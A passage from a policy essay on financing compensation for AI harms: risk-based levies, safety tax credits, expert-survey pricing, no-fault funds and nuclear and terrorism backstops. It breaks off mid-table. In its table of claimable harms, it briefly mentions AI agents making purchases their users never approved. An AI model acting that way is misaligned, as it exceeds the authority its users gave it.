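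| | Developer A (2% failures) | Developer B (10% failures) | Developer B after the programme (5% failures) | B's yearly gain or loss from the programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Flat levy** | $50 million | $50 million | $50 million | −$25 million |
| **Tiered levy** | $20 million | $80 million | $50 million | +$5 million |
| **Sliding levy** | $20 million | $80 million | $42.5 million | +$12.5 million |

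The developers together pay $100 million under either of the first two levies, but only the tiered one gives B a reason to buy the programme. It also leaves A with a $60 million cost advantage, which could matter in a race. In the model in *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, subsidising the more cautious of two competing developers is typically better if its rival sees almost no danger. When their views of the danger are closer, the right policy is unclear.

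The tiers don't reward every improvement. A $10 million programme that cut B's failures from 10% to 8.5% would not reduce its levy, because B would stay in the top tier, and the tiers give A no reason to improve. The sliding levy in the last row charges 0.05% of revenue plus 0.075% for each percentage point of failures, so either developer saves $7.5 million for each point it cuts. The $10 million programme would then save B $11.25 million.

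Tiers also make luck more important. A developer whose true failure rate is 3.5% would have about a one-in-six chance of failing fewer than 3% of 1,000 test jobs. If it could take the test five times and submit its best result, it would reach the lowest tier about 60% of the time and save $30 million. The testers should therefore choose the jobs, keep them secret and count every attempt.

The numbers would be right only if B's agents caused about $60 million more uncompensated harm a year than A's. If the true difference were $600 million, the levy would give B a tenth of the incentive it should. The FDIC's first risk-based rates probably had the same problem.

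### Proposals that reward safety

Most proposals for using taxes to make AI safer would reward research instead of charging for risk. *AI Security Tax Incentive* (2025), a memo from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes a 25% tax credit for developers' research on safety and security. To qualify, a developer would have to spend more than in the previous year, publish its findings and maintain a public policy for managing the risks of its models. The credit would expire after ten years unless Congress renewed it.

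ARI does not make clear whether the credit would apply to all of a developer's safety spending or only the increase. If spending rose from $100 million to $140 million, the credit would be $35 million if it applied to all spending and $10 million if it applied only to the increase. Either way, a developer could get more credit by varying its spending. One that spent $150 million every year would get no credit after the first year, while one that alternated between $100 million and $200 million would qualify every second year.

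The qualifying research covers eight areas, including bias and collaboration between humans and AI, so a developer might be able to relabel ordinary product work as qualifying research. A bigger problem for the companies that matter most is that a credit against income tax is worth little to a developer that owes none, unless the government pays it in cash or lets the developer save it for later.

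In *Racing to Safety*, Eyal-Cohen and Arbel propose a broader set of incentives. They say AI labs invest tens to hundreds of times more in making systems powerful than in making them safe. They would add a credit for safety research, encourage consumers to buy secure products, and take back tax benefits from unsafe developers to pay for public safety work. Taking back benefits comes closest to a risk-based levy, since a developer's bill would depend on its safety. But someone would still have to decide which developers were unsafe, and a developer with few tax benefits would have little to lose.

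Eyal-Cohen and Arbel prefer tax incentives partly because charges imposed only on American companies could help China. AI Frontiers' *Catalytic Regulation* also favours rewards over penalties and cites Volvo, which built its reputation on safety. The lawyer Reuven Avi-Yonah has suggested using the tax system against false outputs and copyright infringement in *Can Tax Policy Help Us Control Artificial Intelligence?* (2025).

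Rewards are easier to enact than charges, but they don't discourage dangerous releases or raise money for victims. They also usually pay for effort rather than results, so a developer could spend $140 million on research that makes none of its products safer and still collect the credit.

### Asking experts to set the rate

Trout's 2024 proposal comes closer to a fee that follows risk. Developers training models above a certain level of effective compute would pay the government a fee for each training run. In return, the government would indemnify them against disasters too large to insure. A government agency would estimate how much damage each kind of disaster would do, and experts, including the developers, would estimate how likely it was in a regular survey.

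Accurate forecasts of a catastrophe that may never happen are hard to reward. A prediction market, where traders bet on future events, could take decades to show who was right. Trout would instead use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method that can score forecasts before the outcome is known. Each expert answers a question and predicts how the others will answer, and the method rewards answers that are more common than the group predicted.

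Suppose experts are asked whether a particular disaster has more than a 1% chance of happening within a year. If they predict that 15% of them will answer yes and 30% do, those who answered yes earn more. This rewards honesty because someone with a private reason to worry will usually expect more colleagues to share the worry than the group as a whole expects.

Developers would still want to make the risk look small, because they pay the fee. Trout suggests making the rewards for honest answers much larger, or ignoring a developer's own answers when calculating its fee. Under the second option, each developer would gain by exaggerating the danger its rivals pose. Trout would therefore fine developers that collude, reward whistleblowers and have independent experts make up the vast majority of respondents.

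A levy based on the survey might also fail to reward careful developers. Trout's sample question asks how likely a disaster is for a model trained on a given amount of compute. If every question were like that, careful and careless developers would pay the same fee for models trained with the same amount of compute, and the survey would only improve the estimate behind a flat levy. Rewarding care would require questions about each developer, but outside experts know much less about individual developers, and the employees who know most have the strongest reasons to mislead. Trout acknowledges that the method needs more testing.

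Trout would use some of the fees to match developers' spending on shared safety research. Under the formula, quadratic financing, a project's total budget is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If four developers each gave $1 million to a project, it would receive $16 million, of which the government would pay $12 million. If one developer gave $4 million alone, the government would add nothing. This would help fund research that every developer wants but would rather leave to someone else.

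### Levies with other purposes

New York has passed a levy on AI developers that does not follow risk. Under the bill text published by the New York State Senate, large frontier developers pay "pro rata shares" of the cost of running the office that oversees them. The levy applies to companies that had at least $500 million of revenue in the previous year and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. If the office cost $20 million and eight developers shared the cost equally, each would pay $2.5 million regardless of how safe it was.

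The office may be more useful than the charge, because it will collect information a risk-based levy would need. Besides incident reports, the largest developers must send it summaries, normally every three months, of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. But the federal government could challenge the law. President Trump has ordered agencies to oppose state AI laws they consider too burdensome, and DWT thinks New York's could be a prime target.

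Other tax proposals mostly aim to share the gains from AI. Ramzanali lists 34 ways to tax it, including taxes on data centres, chips, data, revenue, tokens and robots, but none is based on a developer's safety. Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (June 2026) described proposals in Congress to tax tokens and the energy that data centres use, and named Senator Elizabeth Warren as a leading supporter of taxing the industry. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) covers taxes on electricity, carbon emissions and computing operations, which would encourage developers to be more efficient but not to prevent accidents.

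Three American proposals would spread the gains in different ways:

- A bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs if AI causes mass unemployment, with the money going to housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care (Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*).
- Senator Bernie Sanders would have the federal government take a 50% share in leading AI companies to start a public sovereign wealth fund (Bramwell (2026), in *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*).
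- Senator Mark Kelly wants technology firms to pay into a fund for workers, infrastructure and environmental damage.

A British think tank has suggested a token tax simply to help the government's finances (McElroy 2026, *Tax on AI tokens could fill UK fiscal slump*).

Faivre and Cen also discuss taxes to compensate writers and artists whose work developers used for training. The state could charge for the amount of human-made training data, or give a discount to firms that pay creators. Such a levy should rise with the amount of creative work a developer uses, and a levy for displaced workers should rise with the jobs lost or the profits made. Neither purpose justifies charging B more than A. But if Congress created a token tax, it could later vary the rate according to safety tests without building a new collection system.

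### Objections

A levy could encourage care even though nobody knows the right rate. The industry's record is too short to distinguish dangers that differ by a factor of 20, but a developer's incentive to take care depends mostly on the difference between the rates for safe and dangerous developers. The state could set a useful difference without knowing the true chance of a catastrophe, provided that the tests correctly identified which developer was more dangerous. If it overcharged A and B by $20 million each, they might drop some worthwhile products, but B would still save the same amount by improving its agents. Faivre and Cen add that a government can set a tax below its estimate of the harm, which limits the damage if the estimate is too high.

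Testing costs could burden small developers more than the levy. A $2 million test is trivial to a company with $10 billion of revenue but could ruin one with $5 million. A revenue threshold like New York's would protect small firms, but it can create a jump in the bill. Under a 0.8% levy with a $500 million threshold, a company would owe nothing just below the threshold and $4 million on reaching it. Charging the levy only on revenue above the threshold would remove the jump.

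Open-weight developers, which let anyone download their models, are harder to charge. They may earn nothing from a model and cannot count its users, so they would escape a levy on revenue or tokens. A levy on release would apply to them, but they would have no customers to pass it on to, and some would stop publishing models that do more good than harm. Faivre and Cen mention exempting open-weight models from some taxes. That might be reasonable for a tax on profits, but exempting them from a levy on harm would leave out models that fraudsters can run privately, and the victims of those frauds have the least chance of finding anyone to sue.

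Developers could also move abroad to avoid the levy. This is a serious problem for taxes on training or data centres, and Faivre and Cen think limiting it would take coordination between governments. A levy on sales is harder to escape because it applies where the customer is. Irwin and colleagues give this as a main advantage of token taxes, and many governments already make foreign sellers of digital services collect tax from their customers. But a sales levy cannot reach a free model from another country, or a fraudster abroad who uses such a model to call victims at home.

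Some harms may be wrong to price at all. Faivre and Cen argue that a tax on privacy violations or discrimination could imply that a company may commit them as long as it pays. The same concern applies if a test shows that a model would help someone build a biological weapon. Charging the developer 0.8% of its revenue would be a poor substitute for stopping the release.

Finally, governments may spend the money on something else. B would still have the same incentive to be careful, because it saves $30 million either way, but the law would have to reserve the money for victims to protect them. Even then, the levy would raise less as developers became safer. If B bought its safety programme, the tiered levy would raise $70 million a year instead of $100 million, and a government that relied on the full amount might be tempted to make the tests harder or stop rewarding improvement. Meanwhile,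 developers would lobby for easier tests, and Faivre and Cen expect them to be better organised than the people the money is meant to help.

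## Can a no-fault fund compensate people who cannot prove who harmed them?

A levy can collect money for harms that nobody can trace, but someone still has to decide which victims should receive it. A no-fault compensation fund makes that decision without considering whether anyone was careless. The American fund for vaccine injuries is a good example of how such a fund works, because it has taken claims since 1988 and publishes its results every month.

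### How the vaccine programme works

Congress created the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program in 1986 because it feared that lawsuits against manufacturers would cause vaccine shortages. The programme now covers 16 vaccines, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters* (2026).

The money comes from a tax on each vaccine dose. HRSA (2025), the federal health agency that helps to run the programme, explains that the tax is $0.75 for each disease the dose prevents, so a combined vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella is taxed at $2.25. The programme cannot pay for injuries from a new vaccine until Congress taxes that vaccine.

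An injured person files a petition against the US health secretary, not the manufacturer. HRSA's medical reviewers study the records, government lawyers represent the secretary, and a court officer called a special master decides the case.

The petitioner doesn't have to show that anyone was careless, but does have to show that the vaccine caused the injury. The easier way to do this is to use the Vaccine Injury Table, which lists injuries for each vaccine and how soon the symptoms must appear. For example, it lists anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, within four hours of a tetanus vaccine. If the injury and its timing match the table, the law presumes that the vaccine caused it, and the government has to pay unless it can prove another cause.

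Someone whose injury is not listed in the table has to prove that the vaccine caused it. They need a medical theory of how the vaccine could do such harm, a logical sequence of events showing that it did so in their case, and symptoms that began at a plausible time. The special master must find it more likely than not that the vaccine was responsible.

A successful petitioner receives money for medical care and lost earnings, plus up to $250,000 for pain and suffering. The payment for a death is $250,000. The fund also pays the petitioner's lawyers, even if the petition fails, as long as the petitioner filed it in good faith and with a reasonable basis. The lawyers may not charge their clients anything more.

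In return, the law restricts lawsuits. Anyone seeking more than $1,000 from a manufacturer or the person who gave the injection has to go through the programme first. After the special master rules, the petitioner can accept the result and give up the right to sue, or reject it and go to court. A petitioner can also leave the programme if the special master has not ruled within 240 days. The law generally bars claims over unavoidable side effects, even in court.

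### Claims, delays and costs

By 1 August 2026, the programme had received about 30,100 petitions and decided 26,670 of them, according to HRSA's *Data & Statistics* (2026). Almost exactly half of the decided petitions led to compensation. That average includes more than 4,300 dismissals in 2011 and 2012, mostly of claims that vaccines had caused autism. In the 2025 financial year, the programme compensated 1,049 of the 1,307 petitioners whose cases it decided, or 80%.

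About 60% of vaccine injury awards come from settlements in which the government has not accepted that the vaccine caused the injury, so compensation is not proof that it did. Pearlman (2025), in *Report from the Department of Justice*, counts 1,452 compensated cases between June 2024 and November 2025, of which the government had conceded 592.

Awards are rare. HRSA says the programme compensated about one person for every million vaccine doses distributed between 2006 and 2024, but its own totals of 11,050 awards and 5.65 billion doses give a rate of nearly two per million.

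Congress wanted petitions to the Vaccine Injury Compensation Program decided within 240 days, but HRSA says decisions take two to three years on average. The Congressional Research Service's *Vaccine Injury Compensation Program* (2026) cites a 2014 study by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes. That study put the average wait at 5.5 years for petitions from 1999 onwards, or about 3.5 years without the autism cases. More than 3,400 petitions were waiting in September 2025. The law allows only eight special masters to decide them, although the number of new petitions a year had risen by 62% in a decade.

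Some petitioners use the delay to leave the fund. One lawyer filed and then withdrew about 320 cases so that the clients could sue, many of them in a joint action against Merck over its Gardasil vaccine. A special master refused to award the lawyer's fees in one case, partly because the lawyer had not reviewed the medical records before filing.

Over its lifetime the programme has paid petitioners $5.02 billion and their lawyers $650 million, which is 13 cents in legal fees for each dollar of compensation. Shavell's estimate for ordinary lawsuits is a dollar or more, but it covers more kinds of cost. The 13 cents excludes special masters, government lawyers and medical reviewers, whom Congress pays for separately.

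The fees have also been rising. In 2025 they came to $64 million, or 45 cents for each dollar of the $143 million in compensation. The average award had fallen from about $400,000 in 2015 to about $138,000, but a lawyer still has to gather records and argue each case. Removing the question of fault therefore saves less when claims are small, as many AI claims would be.

A second American fund shows how much the rules for proving cause matter. It covers COVID-19 vaccines and other emergency treatments, and also requires no proof of fault. By 1 June 2026 it had decided 8,004 claims and found 149 eligible, less than 2%, according to HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026). Some claims were refused because medical records were missing. But HRSA decides the claims itself and the fund does not pay for a lawyer, so claimants have less help proving their case.

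### New Zealand and Florida

New Zealand's scheme, which began in 1974, covers personal injury from almost any accident. Someone who breaks a leg does not need to show whether a driver, a ladder or a robot was responsible. Employers, workers and vehicle owners pay levies that partly reflect risk. For example, people who drive more pay more because a fuel tax provides some of the money. In exchange, injured people cannot sue for compensation.

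The agency decides claims much faster than the vaccine programme does. It has 21 days to decide a straightforward claim, and if it misses its deadline, the claimant is covered automatically. It can be this quick because it does not have to work out which product caused the injury. However, the public pays for about two million claims a year in a country of some five million people.

New Zealanders may take less care because nobody can sue them. This is hard to test because the whole country changed its rules at once, leaving no region under the old rules for comparison.

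The scheme would help few of the AI victims discussed so far. It does not pay for property or for money lost to fraud, and it covers mental injury only in certain circumstances, such as after a physical injury or some crimes.

Florida's fund for birth injuries is much narrower. It covers babies with severe, permanent brain or spinal cord damage caused by physical force or a lack of oxygen during birth. Participating doctors pay $5,000 a year and hospitals pay $50 a birth. Families usually give up the right to sue for malpractice, and an administrative judge decides whether a child qualifies.

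The narrow definition keeps the number of claims low, but each child may need care for life, so the fund must hold large reserves. By 2021 it had more than $1 billion, while parents complained that it was refusing to pay for care their children needed. That year the legislature raised the payment to parents from $100,000 to $250,000. A public fund can evidently be as reluctant to pay as a private insurer, and its claimants have given up the right to sue.

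Doctors contribute the same amount whatever their record, so the contributions give them no reason to be more careful. But the fund accepts so few children each year that nobody could tell from its claims whether births in Florida had become safer or more dangerous.

### Funds proposed for AI

*The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (Erdélyi and Erdélyi, 2019) proposes "AI guarantee schemes", modelled on the funds that protect bank depositors, to pay when nobody could have foreseen an AI failure or when a lawsuit would be too expensive or complicated. The law usually holds people liable only for harm they could have foreseen, and some AI failures are hard to foresee. For example, one image classifier learned to tell wolves from huskies by detecting snow, because every wolf in its training pictures stood in snow.

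They would make developers join, so that the safest could not leave, and collect the money in advance. They also describe an earlier proposal by the law professor Tracy Pearl for a fund to cover self-driving car crashes. Other scholars have since suggested a fund for the European Union, and *Bridging Liability Gaps in the Age of AI* (Tran, 2025) suggests one for regulatory sandboxes, in which firms test new products in the real world under supervision while regulators relax some of the rules.

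| Proposal | Harms covered | Who pays | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Guarantee schemes** (Erdélyi and Erdélyi) | Unforeseeable harms, and claims too costly or complex for court | AI companies, according to risk | An agency for each sector, such as health or finance |
| **Self-driving car fund** (Pearl) | Deaths and injuries in crashes | Buyers and sellers, through a sales tax | The federal road safety agency |
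| **EU fund** (2024 proposal) | Death, physical injury and mental injury from "high-risk" AI | Companies that put the systems on the market, or distributors if those companies are outside the EU | One person for simple claims, three for complex ones |
| **Sandbox fund** (Tran) | Harm from AI that firms test under official supervision | The state | Left open |

The EU fund would be the easiest to claim from, because a victim would not have to show that the AI system was defective. But it would miss most of the harms that are hardest to take to court. Although the EU's AI Act treats systems that decide who gets a loan as high-risk, the fund would pay nothing to a borrower charged too much interest, because the loss is financial and not a harm to health. It would usually not cover voice-cloning tools either, because they would not count as high-risk.

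Tran has a good argument for making the state pay for harm in a regulatory sandbox, because a government that relaxes its rules so that a firm can experiment on the public helps to create the risk. The argument does not extend easily to products that firms sell in the ordinary way. Tran has yet to work out what the fund would cost or whether victims could still sue.

In 2019, Erdélyi and Erdélyi thought a crisis large enough to empty the fund was very unlikely, so they saw little need for a way to raise more money afterwards. The bugs in widely used software and the large cyberattacks that insurers now worry about make such a crisis look much more likely.

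South Africa came closest to making such a fund official policy. A draft national policy published in April 2026 proposed an AI Insurance Superfund for people harmed by AI when it is unclear who is liable (Khanyile, 2026). The Citizen's *SA Draft AI Policy unveils superfund and sweeping oversight framework* reports that the fund was modelled on the country's troubled Road Accident Fund and would include people harmed by algorithmic bias among those it compensates.

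The Road Accident Fund is an odd model for cases of unclear liability. It can pay someone injured by an unidentified driver, but the claimant still has to show that the driver was at fault. Copying that rule would leave people harmed by AI with much the same problem of proof that they have in court.

The proposal is no longer active because the communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft on 26 April after finding that its reference list included fictitious sources (SAnews, *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy*, 2026). The cabinet approved the withdrawal in June, and ITWeb (2026) reports that a notice dated 12 June withdrew the draft "in its entirety". A new version is due before the cabinet by March 2027, with public comment only after that (van Rooyen, *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline*, 2026). It may or may not include the Superfund.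 In late November, officials told a parliamentary committee that they had no mandate to brief it on the new draft (Whitehead, *SA Officials Fail to Brief Parliament on AI Policy Redraft*, 2026).

### What would a table of AI injuries contain?

A presumption of cause is fair when most of the people it covers really were harmed by the product. The share can be estimated by comparing how often the injury happens to people exposed to the product with how often it would have happened to them anyway:

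Share caused by the product = 1 − (rate without exposure ÷ rate with exposure)

If an illness strikes three people per million in the week after a vaccine, and one per million in an ordinary week, the vaccine caused about two-thirds of the cases. A fund that presumes the vaccine caused all of them will sometimes pay the wrong person, but it will be right more often than not. If the illness is less than twice as common after the vaccine as in an ordinary week, most of the money goes to people the vaccine did not harm.

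Psychosis among chatbot users might fail this test. If 450,000 of Hilbert's 630,000 ChatGPT users with signs of psychosis or mania would have shown them anyway, the chatbot would be responsible for 29% of the cases. A fund that presumed causation would then pay 180,000 people whom ChatGPT had harmed and 450,000 whom it had not. Nobody knows the true background rate for these users, so nobody can say whether the injury passes the test.

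Other AI harms leave better evidence. If a chatbot recommends ten times the safe dose of a drug, and a hospital treats the user the next day for exactly that overdose, few other explanations are likely. A first table might look like this:

| Harm | What the claimant would show | What would defeat the claim |
|---|---|---|
| **Overdose after a chatbot's advice** | A chat log and a hospital record with matching doses, no more than two days apart | Evidence that the person had already decided to take that dose |
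| **Ransom paid after a call in a relative's voice** | Phone and bank records, a prompt police report, and proof that the relative did not make the call | A link between the claimant and whoever received the money |
| **Purchase that an AI agent made without permission** | The agent's log and the receipt | A record that the customer approved it |
| **Psychosis after heavy chatbot use** | No presumption; the claimant would have to prove the cause | |

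The developer usually holds the chat log, so the law would have to make developers keep logs and hand them over. A sensible rule would be to presume in the claimant's favour if the log is missing.

Someone would also have to decide what goes on the table, and the vaccine programme shows that this can become political. The health secretary added shoulder injuries from badly placed injections in 2017. Another secretary issued a rule removing them in January 2021, and the department later rescinded that rule. The Congressional Research Service notes press speculation that the current secretary may try to add autism. AI companies would lobby hard over a table that determined their contributions, and so would lawyers for the people it left out.

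### The ransom call

The main problem for the family that paid a ransom after hearing a cloned voice is that it has nobody to sue, and a fund solves this. EU law already requires each member state to have a body that compensates people injured by unidentified or uninsured vehicles. In Germany, motor insurers and others pay for this body, and each insurer's contribution depends on the number and type of vehicles it covers.

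The comparison with hit-and-run compensation fails in two ways. A hit-and-run victim can usually tell that a vehicle was involved, but a family may not know whether the voice on the phone was cloned or a human impersonator's. And nearly every vehicle in Germany has an insurer that can contribute, while fraudsters can use free models whose developers earn nothing and pay no levy. Companies that sell voice tools would therefore be paying partly for crimes committed with other developers' tools.

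False claims are a bigger danger for a fund covering AI harms than for one covering vaccine injuries. A doctor's record of a serious illness is hard to fake, but a claimant could fake a voice-cloning scam by sending $10,000 to a friend, making the recording with an AI tool, and filing a police report.

Suppose that each year 10,000 real victims and 2,000 impostors apply to the fund. Investigators catch 90% of the impostors but also wrongly reject 10% of the real victims. The fund then pays 9,000 victims and 200 impostors, which most people would accept. If word spreads and 50,000 impostors apply, the same checks let 5,000 of them through, and more than a third of the payments go to fraudsters. Stricter checks that caught 98% of impostors would let only 1,000 through. But if those checks also rejected 30% of real victims, 3,000 victims would get nothing, up from 1,000.

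Because of this danger, EU law lets countries limit or exclude payments for property damage when nobody can identify the vehicle. A driver who has hit a wall can easily blame a car that never existed. Voice-cloning fraud usually costs its victims only money, so claims for it resemble those that countries may refuse.

The fund could still discourage false claims by paying only part of each loss, say 80%, which would also leave families with a reason to check before sending money. It could also check the account that received the payment. A bank can often tell whether that account also took payments from strangers, which would support the claim, or belongs to a relative of the claimant, which would weaken it. The fund could pay lawyers only for claims with a reasonable basis, as the vaccine programme does.

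It may be simpler to make banks pay. Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most customers who are tricked by fraudsters into making domestic transfers, up to £85,000. The sending and receiving banks split the cost, and the victim does not need to show that AI was involved. Banks can also delay suspicious payments and close the accounts that receive them, so the charge falls on firms that can prevent some of the fraud. However, the rule gives developers no reason to make voice cloning harder to misuse.

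### The unwanted eggs

A vaccine-style fund would not be practical for a loss as small as $31.43. In 2025 the vaccine programme spent about $61,000 on petitioners' lawyers for each award it paid. Even if an AI fund could process a claim at a cost of $50, it would spend more on processing than on compensating the customer. Erdélyi and Erdélyi note the widespread view that guarantee schemes should cover only substantial losses.

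The fund could pay everyone affected without requiring claims. If an agent made unwanted purchases for a million customers, the developer's logs would show who they were and how much each had lost. But the developer would then be known, so a regulator could order it to refund them. A fund would be needed only if the developer had gone bankrupt.

Discriminatory lending is harder to compensate because statistics can show how much lenders overcharge Black and Latinx borrowers in total without showing which borrowers paid too much. A fund could divide that total among all Black and Latinx borrowers in proportion to the size of their loans. Some would receive money for a surcharge they never paid, and others would get back less than they lost. That may be better than leaving every victim with nothing, but it would do little to deter discrimination unless the responsible lenders financed the fund.

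### Does anyone still have a reason to be careful?

The main objection to no-fault funds is that they pay victims without deterring anyone from causing harm. A vaccine manufacturer owes $0.75 for each disease a dose prevents, however many people the vaccine injures. Most shoulder injuries from vaccination happen because the injection was given in the wrong place, but the manufacturer's tax pays for them, and the law protects the person who gave the injection from most lawsuits.

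Replacing lawsuits with a fund can work for vaccines because regulators decide whether a vaccine is safe enough before anyone can sell it. Most AI models need no such approval, so replacing lawsuits would remove one of the few pressures on their developers to make them safe.

A no-fault fund's effect on developers' incentive to prevent harm would depend on how often victims would otherwise win in court. Suppose ten developers share the fund's costs equally, and one of them can prevent $50 million of harm a year. Preventing that harm would cut its contribution by $5 million. If victims could sue instead and recovered their losses 30% of the time, it would save the developer $15 million, so the fund would weaken the incentive by two-thirds. For untraceable fraud, where victims recover almost nothing, the fund would slightly strengthen the incentive. If a fixed tax like the one on vaccines financed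 the fund, the developer would save nothing by preventing harm.

This suggests letting the fund take the cases courts can't handle, while leaving victims free to sue a developer they can identify. Erdélyi and Erdélyi would instead ask claimants to give up their right to sue once they accept payment. That is reasonable if the fund takes over the claim, but much less reasonable if the claim disappears.

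A fund that takes over victims' claims can recover money from careless firms. The 2024 EU proposal raises this possibility, and the American oil spill fund already does it. Erdélyi and Erdélyi warn that recovery brings back what the fund was meant to avoid, a slow and expensive inquiry into who caused the harm. But the fund can pay victims first and sue later, so they need not wait for that inquiry. It can also combine claims that are too small to pursue separately, for example turning ten thousand losses of $5,000 into one $50 million lawsuit.

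Contributions could also rise with a developer's risk, measured for example by the safety tests that a levy might use. Erdélyi and Erdélyi strongly favour this, partly because companies would see it as fairer. Setting contributions by risk would be easier for a fund that covered named chatbots than for one that covered anonymous fraud, because the fund's claims would show which chatbots did the most harm.

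Those records might be the fund's most useful contribution to safety. Insurers have almost no data on AI losses, while the vaccine programme publishes the number of awards and doses for each vaccine. From 2006 to 2024 it compensated about 3.1 people per million doses of flu vaccine, 1.3 for HPV and 0.4 for rotavirus. Similar figures for AI, such as overdoses per million medical conversations, would help insurers set prices and regulators decide what to inspect. Pearl's proposal would go further by requiring car makers to share data and join programmes to improve their designs before they could take part.

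The vaccine figures would not help set a risk-based charge because HRSA combines data from all manufacturers of each type of vaccine to protect their confidentiality. It also counts settlements in which the vaccine may not have caused the injury. To set such a charge, an AI fund would have to record which developer's system was involved and how strong the evidence was that it caused the harm. Developers would probably ask the fund to keep both secret.

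The fund's records could also help trace some fraud that victims cannot trace themselves. A family with one recording cannot afford to find out which tool made the voice, but a fund with 10,000 recordings could pay experts to look for traces of particular models. If they matched 2,000 calls to one company's product, the fund could raise that company's contribution or sue it. The experts might fail, because phone lines degrade sound and fraudsters would try to remove any traces.

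So far, these replies have little evidence behind them. Erdélyi and Erdélyi argue from financial regulation and do not test whether their schemes would make developers more careful. The EU proposal calls for a study of the incentives its fund would create.

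## Who pays when the loss is larger than any policy or fund?

A compensation fund can run out of money, and insurers seem willing to cover a frontier developer for only a few hundred million dollars. If an accident costs $20 billion, either somebody else pays the rest or the victims are not fully compensated. The Price-Anderson Act has addressed this problem for the American nuclear industry since 1957, and several proposals for AI catastrophes borrow from it.

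### The nuclear scheme layer by layer

If an American reactor releases radiation, its owner is liable for all harm to the public. After a severe release, the owner must give up most of its legal defences, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). Other American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents, so victims do not have to work out whose insurer to pursue.

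| Source of money | Most it would pay for one accident |
|---|---|
| Private insurance for the site | $500 million |
| Contributions from 95 reactors, up to $158 million each | $15 billion |
| A 5% surcharge on those contributions | $750 million |
| **Cap on the industry's liability** | **$16.3 billion** |
| Anything above the cap | Whatever Congress decides |

Owners buy the site insurance every year but make the shared contributions only after an accident. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy* (2026) counts 94 licensed reactors at 54 sites, and one closed reactor in California still belongs to the scheme. No reactor has to contribute more than $24.7 million a year, so each reactor's full $158 million would take more than six years to arrive. The limit protects owners from a sudden bill but could delay compensation to victims.

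Above the cap, the act requires Congress to consider further relief but does not say where the money would come from. The federal government is therefore not bound to act as the final insurer, as descriptions of the scheme often suggest. The Fukushima disaster of 2011, in which three Japanese reactors released radiation, has cost the public more than $90 billion. The cap for a similar accident at an American site would be $47.8 billion, because it applies separately to each of the three reactors' releases.

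Only the site insurance has ever paid out. The largest payout, for the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, came to about $71 million, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. Insurers gave evacuated families money for living expenses, and some families returned what they didn't use, as the insurers had asked. This is good evidence that the scheme can pay modest claims quickly, but nobody knows how well it would collect $15 billion.

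### Why nuclear operators watch one another

Nuclear site insurance gives owners a small financial reward for care. Inspections affect the premium, but a site with one reactor pays about $1.1 million a year on average, so even a 40% difference between plants is worth less than $500,000. That average premium is 0.22% of the policy limit. Insurers mentioned rates of 6% to 10% to Trout for AI catastrophe cover, which is 27 to 45 times as much per dollar of cover.

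The shared contributions give an owner little extra reason to be careful at its own plant, because the plant that has the accident contributes no more than the others. But they do give it a reason to care about safety at other companies' plants, since a company with ten reactors could owe $1.66 billion for an accident at one of them. The cap limits this incentive, because the industry owes nothing more once damage exceeds $16.3 billion.

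An owner's strongest reason to be careful is probably that an accident can destroy its own reactor. Trout and colleagues say that Three Mile Island made operators realise how much they could lose this way without insurance. The operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and shares what it learns.

Membership of the institute is voluntary in theory but required in practice. The regulator requires at least $1.06 billion of property insurance at each site to pay for stabilising and cleaning up a damaged reactor. Only Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, the operators' mutual, sells this insurance, and its members must join the institute (Trout 2024, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*). So an owner can't run a reactor without accepting inspections by a body that other operators control.

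The institute can be forceful. When one electricity company ignored its warnings, the institute went to the company's board and to the regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. Serious incidents have fallen sharply since 1979, but the regulator also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from operators policing one another.

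### How governments back terrorism insurance

The people who cause terrorism losses do not pay for the insurance scheme, so it has no equivalent of the careless operator. After insurers began excluding terrorism in 2001, Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA), which requires insurers to offer businesses terrorism cover and commits the federal government to repaying insurers part of what they pay out in claims.

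The Congressional Research Service's *The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA)* (2026) explains how the Treasury shares insurers' losses from terrorism. The treasury secretary must certify the attack, and insured losses from terrorism that year must exceed $200 million. Each insurer pays a deductible equal to 20% of its yearly premiums for the types of insurance the law covers. The Treasury pays 80% of the insurer's losses above that amount.

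Suppose an insurer with $10 billion of these premiums owes $5 billion in claims and no other insurer is hit. It pays the first $2 billion and a fifth of the remaining $3 billion, for a total of $2.6 billion. The Treasury pays $2.4 billion.

The government charges nothing in advance for this promise, but after an attack of this size it must recover 140% of what it paid, or $3.36 billion, through a surcharge on commercial insurance generally. Once insured losses pass a threshold, which was about $53.3 billion in 2025, it must recover a smaller share. If an attack cost $100 billion and the Treasury paid $60 billion of it, the Treasury would have to recover only $18.6 billion, though it could choose to collect more. The programme covers no losses above $100 billion a year, according to the Federal Insurance Office's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026).

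Trout and colleagues call TRIA a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has created moral hazard. It is closer to a subsidy after a huge attack than after a moderate one, when the government uses a surcharge to recover more than it spent. But businesses that protected their buildings well also pay the surcharge, so it doesn't reward them for doing so.

Britain's Pool Re collects premiums from its member insurers to build up a fund before any terrorist attack. Insurers and the government created Pool Re in 1993, after IRA bombs had driven reinsurers out of the market, and CSIS notes that it has covered physical damage from cyberterrorism since 2018. If the fund ran out, the British Treasury would lend Pool Re money, and Pool Re would repay the loan from later premiums. Pool Re pays the Treasury for this guarantee.

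| | Price-Anderson | TRIA | Pool Re |
|---|---|---|---|
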